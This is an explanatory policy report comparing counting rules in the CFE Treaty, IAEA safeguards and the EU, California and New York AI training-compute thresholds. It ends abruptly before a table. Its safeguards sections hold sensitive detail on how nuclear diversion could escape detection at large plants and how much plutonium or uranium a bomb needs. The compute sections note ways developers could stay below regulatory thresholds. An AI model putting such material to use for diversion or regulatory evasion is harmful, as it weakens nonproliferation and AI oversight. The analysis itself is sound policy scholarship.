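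The Soviet Union had to eliminate half of the tanks and artillery inside the treaty area. Half of the 933 tanks came to 466.5, and the American lawyers asked what that meant. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, the Soviet side answered that it would be "absurd" to destroy half a tank and agreed to 467. The statement also let the Soviet Union meet 44 percent of its obligation on armoured vehicles, 753 of 1,725, by turning MT-LBs into look-alikes, which involved taking out seats and welding in racks.

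The Rocket Forces' carriers remained exempt as internal security equipment, but their number was capped at the existing 1,701. Washington had some sympathy with the request for this exemption because it worried about who would guard Soviet nuclear weapons if the country became less stable.

Neither government gave up its reading of Article III. The statement describes the naval equipment as "in the Treaty-limited categories" without settling whether the treaty limits it. It does close the gap for the future, by providing that all such equipment based on land counts "irrespective of assignment" unless a text says otherwise. The negotiators had defined a tank with great care, but both serious disputes were about where a tank was or who owned it.

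### Reductions, suspension and withdrawal

By May 1996 the parties had made more than 58,000 reductions, about as many items as the Soviet Union alone had moved out of the area before signing. *The CFE Treaty Is Dead* (Simonet, 2025) puts the total after 20 years at more than 72,000 items, with more than 5,500 on-site inspections. The treaty did not cause all of the decline in European forces, since the end of the Cold War had given governments their own reasons to cut.

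The treaty named the states in each group, so the groups did not change when the alliances did. The Warsaw Pact had ended as a military alliance by April 1991, before the treaty took effect. When Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, their tanks still counted with the eastern group. That year the parties signed an adapted treaty that replaced the group ceilings with national ones. NATO members would not ratify it until Russia withdrew troops from Georgia and Moldova, and it never took effect.

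Russia suspended its participation in the CFE Treaty on 12 December 2007. Other parties kept publishing their numbers, though the ceilings no longer restrained many of them. At the start of 2016 the United States declared 108 tanks in the treaty area against a ceiling of 4,006, and Britain 253 against 1,015, according to the UK Ministry of Defence. Russia completed its withdrawal on 7 November 2023. NATO condemned the decision the same day and said its members that were parties to the treaty would suspend it for as long as necessary.

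The definitions may still be useful. Simonet, who worked on the treaty for the French delegation to the OSCE, the European security organisation, suggested in March 2025 that the treaty's categories and procedures could one day serve as a model for a ceasefire in Ukraine. Negotiators could probably reuse the tank definition with little change, though they would need new lists of types. Drones would be harder to deal with because the treaty's definition of a combat aircraft does not mention a pilot. Read literally, it would cover a cheap armed drone with fixed wings, which would then count as one aircraft, the same as a fighter jet.

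## The IAEA's significant quantity

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, sets no limit on nuclear material, unlike the CFE Treaty, which capped each state's tanks. The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states. Every other member may hold as much plutonium and enriched uranium as it likes, provided that it declares the material and does not divert it to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check this, as part of a system of checks called *safeguards*.

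"No diversion" is hard to test unless inspectors know how large a loss they are looking for. A factory that processes tonnes of powder and liquid never has records that match its stock to the gram, so if every missing gram were a violation, every such factory would be in violation. The IAEA therefore uses the *significant quantity*, or SQ, which inspectors compare with the amount that may be missing, never with the amount a state holds.

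### Eight kilograms, 25 and 75

In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) defines an SQ as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The current values are:

| Material | One SQ |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| High-enriched uranium (20 percent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
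| Uranium below 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

Uranium-235 sustains a chain reaction more easily than the other natural forms of uranium. It makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium, and enrichment plants raise the proportion. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and reprocessing plants separate it from the spent fuel. The IAEA calls the first three materials in the table *direct-use*, because a bomb-maker could use them without enriching them or putting them in a reactor. It calls the others *indirect-use*.

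For uranium, the value applies only to the uranium-235. One SQ is about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent, or 125 kg of uranium enriched to exactly 20 percent. At 19.9 percent, 125 kg contains almost as much uranium-235 (24.9 kg) but counts as only a third of an SQ.

Little changes physically when enrichment reaches 20 percent. According to *The categorisation of nuclear material in the context of integrated safeguards*, a paper from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), enriching 5,640 kg of natural uranium to produce 118 kg at 19.9 percent takes 4,510 units of work. Continuing to 25 kg at 93 percent, which is weapons-grade, brings the total to 5,000. A country with uranium just below the 20 percent line has therefore done 90 percent of the work needed to reach weapons-grade. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, calculates that one SQ of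 uranium at the top of the low-enriched range, which weighs 375 kg, can be enriched into about 80 kg of weapons-grade uranium, or three SQs.

None of these values is in the NPT. The 1972 model agreement under which states accept inspections gives the purpose of safeguards as the timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities", but does not define the phrase. The IAEA asked a panel of technical experts, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, to define it. According to Cochran, in 1977 the group proposed numbers for the quantity, the detection time, the probability of detection and the rate of false alarms. It described them as provisional guidelines for planning, and the agency accepted them on that basis.

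The figures for direct-use material are older still. Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, report that the IAEA cites a 1967 United Nations document as the source of these figures. The agency put the values in its first glossary in 1980, and the current edition carries a notice that the glossary has no legal status. Unlike START I's attributed warhead numbers, which were part of a binding agreement, the SQ is an administrative number, so the IAEA could in principle change it without amending a treaty.

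### From a quantity to an inspection schedule

The IAEA's traditional inspection goal for a facility has two components. The *quantity component* requires inspectors to do enough work to conclude that nobody has diverted one SQ or more over an accounting period, usually a year. It is aimed at gradual diversion. The *timeliness component* requires them to check at shorter intervals that nobody has taken an SQ all at once.

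The length of those intervals depends on the *conversion time*, the IAEA's estimate of how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. The agency deliberately makes this estimate pessimistic by assuming that the state has already built the necessary workshops, practised on dummy parts, and finished and tested everything in the bomb except the nuclear material.

| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal | Goal under integrated safeguards |
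|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or high-enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month | 1 month |
| The same, as oxides, other compounds or scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months | 1 year |
| Low-enriched and natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year | 1 year |

*Integrated safeguards* apply in states that have accepted an Additional Protocol and where the IAEA has found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities. The protocol gives inspectors wider access and more information. The IAEA can check used fuel less often in these states because a state would need a secret reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium.

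The one-month goal for metal is longer than the estimated conversion time of 7 to 10 days, so a state could finish its bomb parts before the next inspection. Cochran tested the estimate against the Hiroshima bomb and calculated that Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, must have made the last uranium parts in nine days or less. He therefore considers the estimate reasonable and the one-month goal "puzzling". He argues that even a timely inspection would leave too few days for the IAEA to report to the UN Security Council, let alone for diplomacy to work. The monthly goal may still deter a government that fears exposure, but the IAEA cannot rely on it to stop one that has decided to go ahead.

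The advisory group also set the detection probability at 90 to 95 percent and limited false alarms to 5 percent of cases. The detection probability and the SQ together determine how much inspectors have to measure. In a store of 100 sealed cans, each holding 2 kg of plutonium, anyone who wants 8 kg has to empty four cans, perhaps refilling them with something else. To have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of those four, inspectors must measure 52 cans chosen at random. If the SQ were 4 kg, a diverter would need to empty only two cans, and inspectors would have to measure 78.

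### A plant that handles eight tonnes of plutonium

Counting works for cans and fuel assemblies. It does not work for a large reprocessing plant, where workers chop up used fuel, dissolve it in acid and separate the plutonium through a long series of tanks and pipes. Inspectors there rely on accounts. The operator measures what comes in and goes out and, usually once a year, takes stock of what is in the plant. The difference is the *material unaccounted for*, or MUF:

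MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

With perfect measurements and no losses, the MUF would be zero. In practice it is positive in some years and negative in others, and inspectors have to decide whether a positive figure is too large to be a measurement error.

Consider a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, with an overall measurement error of 1 percent. The standard deviation of its MUF, which is the typical size of a chance error, is 80 kg, or 10 SQs. If errors follow the usual bell curve, the calculation is:

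1. To keep false alarms at 5 percent, inspectors must ignore any MUF below 1.645 standard deviations, or 132 kg.
2. If somebody has taken exactly 132 kg, chance errors will push the MUF below the alarm level half the time. For a 95 percent chance of an alarm, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger.
3. The smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect is therefore 3.29 × 80 = 263 kg, or about 33 SQs.

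Diverting one SQ (8 kg) would raise the chance of an alarm only slightly, from 5 percent when nothing is missing to about 6 percent.

Real plants have come close to this example. In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used the same formula to estimate that the smallest detectable loss at Japan's Rokkasho plant, then still being planned, would be 246 kg (cited in Lyman, 2005, *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*).

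More frequent stocktaking would make smaller losses detectable, because less plutonium would pass through the plant between inventories. For the detectable loss to fall to 8 kg, only 243 kg could pass through, so the operator would have to take stock every 11 days, clearing the equipment and measuring what came out each time. Even then, a patient diverter could take about a kilogram per period and stay well under the alarm level.

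For a time the IAEA openly used a weaker standard at such plants, the *accountancy verification goal*, which it based on what instruments could detect. Lyman found no mention of this goal in the inspection criteria issued in 1991. He grants that the IAEA may have dropped it to tighten standards, but suspects that dropping it also hid how poor the accounts were. The official goal remained 8 kg for plants where accounting alone could not meet it.

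### Seals, cameras and swabs

The IAEA partly compensates for imprecise material accounts with *containment and surveillance*. It puts seals on containers and doors and installs cameras where material could leave. If a seal is intact, inspectors do not need to measure the contents again. At a reprocessing plant, a diverter would have to get the plutonium past the cameras as well as hide the loss in the accounts. These measures don't depend on precise measurement of plutonium, so they are most useful where the accounts are weakest.

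They provide evidence that nobody has moved anything, but they don't measure how much is there. Cochran and Paine accept that these measures are an important addition but warn that they cannot guarantee detection of a well-planned diversion by the plant's operators. The operators know where the cameras point and have legitimate reasons to open equipment.

At enrichment plants, inspectors also swab surfaces and analyse the dust. Cochran quotes Miller's view that this has greatly improved the chances of catching a plant that secretly makes high-enriched uranium, since some particles nearly always escape. But swabs would not reveal a plant that made more low-enriched uranium than it declared, and a small secret plant could use the excess to reach weapons-grade much faster.

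Lyman collected several cases in which the accounts failed to settle the question:

- At a fuel factory in Tokaimura, Japan, the MUF had reached about 69 kg of plutonium by 1994. The operator believed that the plutonium was stuck inside its equipment as dust. The instruments for measuring it there had an error of about 15 percent, or 10 kg, so they could not rule out the diversion of an SQ. The operator refused to cut the equipment open until a campaign group made the discrepancy public. It then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacement, and by November 1996 it had brought the figure below 10 kg.
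- Japan admitted in 2003 that a reprocessing plant at Tokai had measured 206 kg less plutonium than it should have received since 1977. A few months later it attributed 147 kg of this to waste and radioactive decay, which left 59 kg, or about seven SQs.
- At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, a pipe leaked a solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium in 2004 and 2005. The accounting staff were the first to notice that something was wrong, but only after eight months.

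The leak at Thorp was in effect an accidental test of the system. Euratom, Europe's nuclear inspectorate, was supposed to detect the loss of a single SQ there within a month. The loss came to almost 24 SQs, nobody was hiding anything, and the plant's operator had described its accounting as the most advanced in the world.

### Are the values too high?

Cochran and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group that opposed civilian use of plutonium. In August 1994 they wrote to the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, asking him to cut the values for direct-use material by a factor of eight, to 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235. The amount a bomb needs depends on how tightly its designers can compress the material and how large an explosion they want. The two men estimated:

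| Explosive yield | Plutonium, by designers' skill (low / medium / high) | High-enriched uranium (low / medium / high) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3 / 1.5 / 1 kg | 8 / 4 / 2.5 kg |
| 20 kilotons | 6 / 3.5 / 3 kg | 16 / 9 / 5 kg |

The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 contained 6.1 kg of plutonium and had a yield of 20 kilotons. Outside analysts calculated that the same design with 3 kg would still have produced about 1 kiloton, enough to wreck some 40 city blocks. They also report that the United States tested devices with only 1 to 2 kg of plutonium in 1951. Their figures are estimates, but the US Department of Energy has since allowed its experts to say that 4 kg is enough for a weapon. The physicist Richard Garwin, a long-standing government adviser, thought that the significant quantity should be lowered to 4 kg or somewhat less.

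Part of the difference arises because the IAEA's values include material that a bomb-maker would unavoidably lose while converting and machining it. This is one reason the agency warns against confusing an SQ with a critical mass, the amount needed to sustain a chain reaction. The Nagasaki bomb's 6.1 kg plus about 30 percent for losses comes to 8 kg. Cochran and Paine reply that a bomb-maker could recover much of the waste. They also point out that a state could take material from several plants at once, so the amount inspectors look for at each plant should be well below one bomb's worth. That second argument would hold even if a bomb needed 8 kg.

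The IAEA's defenders also argued that the SQ was meant for a country building its first bomb, without the skills of the established nuclear powers. Carson Mark, who had led weapons design work at Los Alamos, agreed that experts could build a bomb with less but doubted that terrorists could, and he called lowering the standard a "self-deluding mistake". But the agency's spokesman, David Kyd, acknowledged in a Wall Street Journal article, which Cochran and Paine reprint, that the IAEA had known for some time that the figures were too high.

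The argument resumed in 2025. *Declassified cable reinforces proliferation concerns about high-assay low-enriched uranium fuel* (Lyman, 2025) described a document from nearly 50 years earlier that partly clarifies the "murky origins" of the safeguards system. In passing, it explained an SQ as roughly the amount needed for one Nagasaki-type weapon. Moore (2025) objected in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that both this explanation and the common description of an SQ as the minimum needed for a bomb were incorrect. He cited the wording of the IAEA's definition and the number's role in planning inspections.

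Moore is right about the definition, but his correction does not justify the 8 kg value. If the IAEA means an amount from which a bomb "cannot be excluded", and a government that builds bombs has confirmed that 4 kg is enough, the definition implies a lower number. Moore acknowledges that there is an arguable "hole" in the system if a state can divert enough for a weapon without setting off an inspection goal. He also notes that the Energy Department uses 4 kg in its own work because it makes different assumptions about the adversary.

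Lyman's article was mainly about the 20 percent line. Many small reactor designs use uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent (HALEU), whereas most of today's power reactors use less than 5 percent. In June 2024, Lyman and four other scientists argued in *Science* that HALEU could be used directly in a weapon, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2024). The American Nuclear Society rejected their concerns in an open letter that September. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) noted that both sides nevertheless recommended a government risk assessment. In January 2025 its head announced that the agency was finalising plans to commission one from the National Academies, according to IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025).

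If the *Science* paper is right, the IAEA's rules are weakest just below 20 percent enrichment. A state could hold 370 kg of uranium enriched to 19.9 percent, slightly less than one SQ, and the agency would aim to detect its diversion within a year. The same amount enriched to 20 percent would be almost three SQs, and if it were fresh, the agency would aim to detect its diversion within a month.

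Plutonium has the opposite problem, since one value covers very different materials. Weapons-grade plutonium contains no more than 7 percent plutonium-240, an isotope that makes a bomb harder to design. Plutonium from power reactors contains 19 percent or more. The SQ is 8 kg for both, and only plutonium with at least 80 percent plutonium-238 is exempt. DFAT considered adding intermediate categories for both elements. It concluded that a new scheme could make inspections too rigid and that IAEA staff could probably allow for the differences informally.

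### Why the number has not moved

The main obstacle is money. Moore estimates that halving the plutonium SQ would require inspections about twice as often, at an agency chronically short of funds. Kyd said in 1994 that the annual cost of inspections, then $68 million, could easily double. The real increase would vary by site. At the store with 100 cans, the number to measure would rise by half, from 52 to 78. But many small stocks that now fall below one SQ would also need frequent inspection, because a state could combine them.

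The governments of the inspected countries have to approve that spending, and they have their own plants to protect. "We are in the hands of our member states," Kyd said. "They set the benchmarks." An executive at the American subsidiary of British Nuclear Fuels, which ran reprocessing plants, claimed the proposal's real aim was to close the industry down. She said companies would have to refit every site to measure smaller quantities.

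Cochran and Paine's own example suggests that she had reason to worry. They imagined a fuel factory in which 15 kg of plutonium a year gets stuck in the equipment, where the operator can measure it to within 10 percent. The uncertainty takes five years to approach the present SQ, reaching 0.1 × 15 × 5 = 7.5 kg. With an SQ of 1 kg, inspectors would have to demand a shutdown and clean-out within the first year. Cochran and Paine intended the change to have this effect, because a state could otherwise hide several bombs' worth of plutonium in the uncertainty.

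At the largest plants, a lower SQ would not improve detection. The smallest detectable loss in the example above is 263 kg whether the SQ is 8 kg or 1 kg, because it depends only on the measurement error. Lowering the SQ would raise that loss from 33 times the official goal to 263 times. A government that agreed to the change would spend money on making its own plants look worse, and it would get little extra security unless it also paid for better instruments or closed the plants.

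The critics have also never agreed on a replacement. They have proposed 4 kg, "somewhat less" and 1 kg, and each figure depends on a judgment about the bomb-maker's skill. Every state can at least apply the 8 kg figure in the same way. Anyone proposing an equivalent quantity for computing would have to make a similar judgment about what a developer could do with it.

Bruno Pellaud, head of the IAEA's safeguards department, replied to Cochran and Paine in September 1994 that repeated reviews had considered the mass of material, its composition, the spread of weapons technology and the cost of inspections, and had found too little reason to change the values. He did not claim that the values were technically correct. He also wrote that safeguards have some probability of detecting a diversion of any size, including one below 8 kg. The agency was still making this argument in 2021, when it told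 Al Jazeera, in *Iran nuclear deal*, that it could detect the diversion of less than one SQ in time.

That fairly describes a store of sealed cans, where inspectors have a reasonable chance of noticing if someone has emptied even one. For a plant that handles eight tonnes a year, "some probability" means about 6 percent from the accounts, hardly more than the false alarm rate. Any better chance of detection has to come from cameras, seals and other checks.

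In the early 1990s the agency learned that some states had nuclear material and sites that they had never declared. Checking the accounts of declared plants would not have revealed these, however small the SQ. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol in 1997 and later with inspection plans tailored to each state. Lyman objects that this response has drawn attention away from basic accounting. He argues that a secret enrichment plant needs uranium from somewhere, and that declared plants are an obvious source.

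### Iran's uranium in significant quantities

The IAEA designed the SQ for planning inspections, but people outside the agency mostly use it to express a stockpile as a number of bombs. The most familiar examples are news reports on Iran, which often give one bomb's worth as about 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, the level of Iran's most highly enriched stock. This figure is the SQ for uranium-235 divided by the enrichment (25 kg ÷ 0.60 = 41.7 kg).

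Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In March 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published *Iran likely transferred highly enriched uranium to Isfahan before the June strikes*, an analysis based on a satellite image taken on 9 June 2025. The image shows a truck with 18 containers outside a tunnel at an underground complex near Isfahan. The analysis concludes that Iran could have moved up to 540 kg of highly enriched uranium to the complex, possibly its entire stock.

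If that is the weight of the uranium alone and all of it was enriched to 60 percent, it contained 324 kg of uranium-235, or 13 SQs. The same weight enriched to 20 percent would be 4.3 SQs. If an SQ were 3 kg, as Cochran and Paine proposed, the same 60 percent stock would be 108 SQs. The number of weapons Iran could build would also depend on its designs, its workshops and whether it enriched the uranium further, so none of these figures is a forecast of that number.

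The satellite image cannot confirm any of them either. It shows containers of a type likely to hold uranium, in a likely place to store it, but their contents are inferred. To establish how many SQs are in the tunnel, inspectors would have to go in, check the containers against Iran's declarations and measure the uranium inside.

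## Training-compute thresholds in AI law

The European Union, California and New York already use a counting rule for AI. All three place extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of training compute. Like the IAEA's significant quantity, these thresholds help officials decide where to look more closely. They don't limit what anyone may own or build, so a developer that carries out the duties can train as large a model as it can afford.

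| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP (a guideline) | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | 10^25 FLOP | The above, plus testing the model, reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting it against theft and attack |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | A public report on each new model, and reports of critical safety incidents |
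| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 operations | Largely the same as California's |

The lowest threshold, 10^23 FLOP, comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission had first proposed 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final texts by the law firm Orrick. It raised the number after noticing that its examples below 10^23 were research models from universities and non-profit groups, which it did not think the law should cover. The threshold is only a guide. A model that just transcribes speech is not a general-purpose model, even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP.

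### A presumption that developers can contest

Under the current wording of the AI Act, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because these are hard to measure, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them (European Commission, *Article 51*).

This works like the deeming clauses in START I, with one large difference. The owner of an empty silo could not escape the count by showing that it was empty, but an AI developer can try to show that its model is less capable than the presumption implies. The European Commission describes the procedure as follows:

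1. Before the main training run starts, the developer estimates how much compute it will use in total.
2. If the estimate is above 10^25, the developer notifies the Commission within two weeks, giving the number to two significant figures and explaining how it arrived at it. If the estimate is lower, the developer keeps track of its compute in case the total passes the line later.
3. With the notification, the developer may argue that its model will not match the most advanced ones. It has to supply evidence, such as actual or forecast scores on standard tests.
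4. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument. Until it accepts, all the duties apply.

Because of the last step, a developer gains nothing by dragging out the dispute, unlike a START I party that had deployed a new kind of weapon and denied that the treaty covered it. A developer also cannot escape by pointing to its safety measures, since the Commission regards those as managing the risk, not as evidence that there is none. The argument becomes harder the further a model is above 10^25, because the Commission considers the size of the excess.

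The European Commission may also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, and neither depends directly on training compute. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

### The unchanged number

Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for example because training methods or chips have improved. The Commission can do this by *delegated act*, without a new law.

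France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), a report for the news service MLex. The prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). But in April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models would probably pass the 10^25 threshold in the coming months.

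The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that began to apply on 27 July 2026, left the training-compute threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations. Six days later, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models, and so began enforcing a threshold that several governments and experts already considered out of date.

### Ten times higher in California and New York

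SB 53, which California's governor approved in September 2025, calls a general-purpose model a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10^26 operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by switching to whole-number arithmetic. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. (*Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of examples, and *reinforcement learning* rewards a model for good answers.)

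Under a second test, a developer whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of its risk assessments. A start-up with less revenue that trains an equally large model has only the lighter duties.

New York's RAISE Act originally combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. As computing became cheaper, a developer could have passed the compute threshold while staying under the cost threshold. On Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 percent of their top speed, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost less than $100 million at any price below $1.42 per chip-hour.

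New York's governor signed an amended version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) adopts California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word. It also replaces a compute-based test for large developers with California's revenue test (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

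In both states, changing the threshold takes a new law. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, lawmakers removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers the bill covered. Instead, the state's technology department makes yearly recommendations to the Legislature. In New York, a new office will publish a yearly report that may recommend changes, starting in 2028.

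### What enters the total

"Training compute" sounds like something a developer can read off a meter, but building a model involves many computations and only some of them are training. The state laws deal with this in a sentence. The European Commission has a general rule, that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and a list of examples:

| Counts | Does not count |
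|---|---|
| Pre-training, the long first run on a large body of data | Testing the model, including attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour |
| Fine-tuning and other later training by the same developer | Research that helps only through what the staff learn from it |
| Generating synthetic data (text or images made by an AI model for use in training), unless the data are public | Generating synthetic data that are publicly available |
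| Synthetic data that the developer generated and then discarded when selecting the best | Failed experiments in making synthetic data, if the developer throws the results away |
| Training any earlier models whose weights, or internal numbers, went into the new one | Training a larger "parent" model from which the new one learned |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning |

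If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the ten.

Failed training runs are not on either list. If a run crashes and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, the earlier compute counts because it helped produce the model's weights. If the developer abandons the run and starts afresh, the earlier compute probably does not count under the general rule, since at most the staff learned something from it. This fits awkwardly with the rule on discarded data. A developer that trains five complete models and sells the best one apparently counts only that model's run, although it used the other four to make the choice.

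The exemption for parent models is more important. In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, which takes much less compute than reaching the same ability from scratch. Suppose a company has a model with 400 billion parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) that took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The company has this model write a trillion *tokens*, or word fragments. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so this takes 2 × 400 billion × 1 trillion = 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The company then trains a model with 30 billion parameters on these and other data, 10 trillion tokens in all, which takes another 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Because the large model's training is exempt, the small model's total is 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the EU threshold, even though it could not have become as good without the large one.

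The exemption can be defended because, if the parent's compute counted, every small model distilled from a large one would pass 10^25, including many that pose little risk. But a company can use the exemption to keep a capable model below the threshold, and the Commission would then have to notice the model and designate it.

### When someone else modifies the model

Any further training by the original developer belongs to the same model and adds to its compute total. Other companies often fine-tune models they did not build, so the law must also specify when they become responsible for the result. Under the European Commission's rule, a company that uses more than a third of the original training compute to modify a model becomes the *provider* of the modified version, with a provider's legal duties. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version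 does too.

For a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for modifications is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could therefore use 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it without becoming its provider, whereas a new model trained with the same amount would exceed the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission chose a relative threshold because fine-tuning on the same data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one, so a fixed number would have treated the two unequally.

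If the modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk. In this example, the modifier has to take responsibility at little more than a quarter of the compute that would apply if it knew the true figure. Modifiers therefore have a reason to ask the original developer for that figure, but the rule gives the developer no reason to share it.

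The Commission concedes that few modifications currently use close to a third of the original model's training compute. This is a weakness if a small amount of extra training can do a lot of harm, for instance by removing a model's refusal to help with weapons. The one-third rule assumes that risk changes roughly in proportion to compute, which is doubtful for this kind of fine-tuning.

California's law has no such fraction. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a frontier model. On a natural reading, this definition does not cover someone who downloads a large model and fine-tunes it with little additional compute, because another company used most of the operations.

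### Two estimates of one training run

Developers may estimate their compute by any method that they believe is accurate to within 30 percent. The European Commission describes two. One starts from the model:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Two of them produce a prediction and four work out how to adjust the parameters after comparing the prediction with the real text. For a model of 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the result is

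6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The other method starts from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation.

*Utilisation* is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Suppose the developer used 16,000 H100s for 60 days, or 5.184 million seconds. The Commission takes the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion operations per second. With 40 percent utilisation, the result is

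16,000 × (5.184 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 ≈ 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

The two answers differ by about 9 percent, and both are more than three times the EU threshold. The invented model is close in size to Meta's Llama 3 405B. Austria's regulator RTR put Llama's training compute at about 3.8 × 10^25, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

The methods require a regulator to see quite different things:

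| Starting from | What the regulator needs | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The number of parameters, the number of tokens and how often the developer reused them, and the design of the model | The model file and the developer's training records |
| The hardware | The type and number of chips, how long they ran, what they were doing and their utilisation | The data centre, its purchase and power records, and its computer logs |

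Anyone can count the parameters of a published model, but the file does not show how many tokens it was trained on. Reusing data can greatly increase that number. One model on the Commission's list of examples was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion. The formula also fits only *dense* models, which use all their parameters for every token, while many newer models use only a fraction of theirs. If the 400-billion-parameter model used only 40 billion parameters for each token, its training would take about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU line.

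A regulator estimating training compute from hardware can establish some of the facts by visiting the building, but not utilisation. The Commission assumes 50 percent in its examples, which would raise the estimate for the 60-day run from 3.3 × 10^25 to 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Assuming full speed gives a ceiling of 8.2 × 10^25, much as counting every missile as fully loaded gave a ceiling on warheads. The regulator would also have to know whether the cluster was training a model or doing inference, which satellite images may not show. At 40 percent utilisation, 16,000 H100s pass 10^25 FLOP in only 18 days of training.

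The arithmetic is easy to agree on, but the inputs come from the developer, and the EU does not routinely inspect data centres to check them. It asks for an estimate and a record of the assumptions behind it, and relies on the threat of fines. Compute can be estimated from either training records or computer logs, which makes it harder to hide, because a developer would have to falsify both and make them match.

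The 30 percent margin matters mainly near the threshold. A developer that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. This error is small compared with how much the relationship between compute and capability has changed.

### How far the count drifts

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less compute, through better designs, data and training methods. The capability that a given amount of compute can produce therefore grows, as the capability of each launcher counted under SALT did, but much faster. Estimates of the rate vary widely.

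In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI compared language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance at predicting text halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of roughly three each year. Their 95 percent interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, or a yearly factor of 1.8 to 5.3. Epoch's later work, which combines scores from many tests of ability, suggests a factor of about six. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how much less compute newer models need to match what the best models could already do, and estimates a yearly factor of 16 to 60.

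The table applies each rate to a threshold of 10^25 FLOP over two years:

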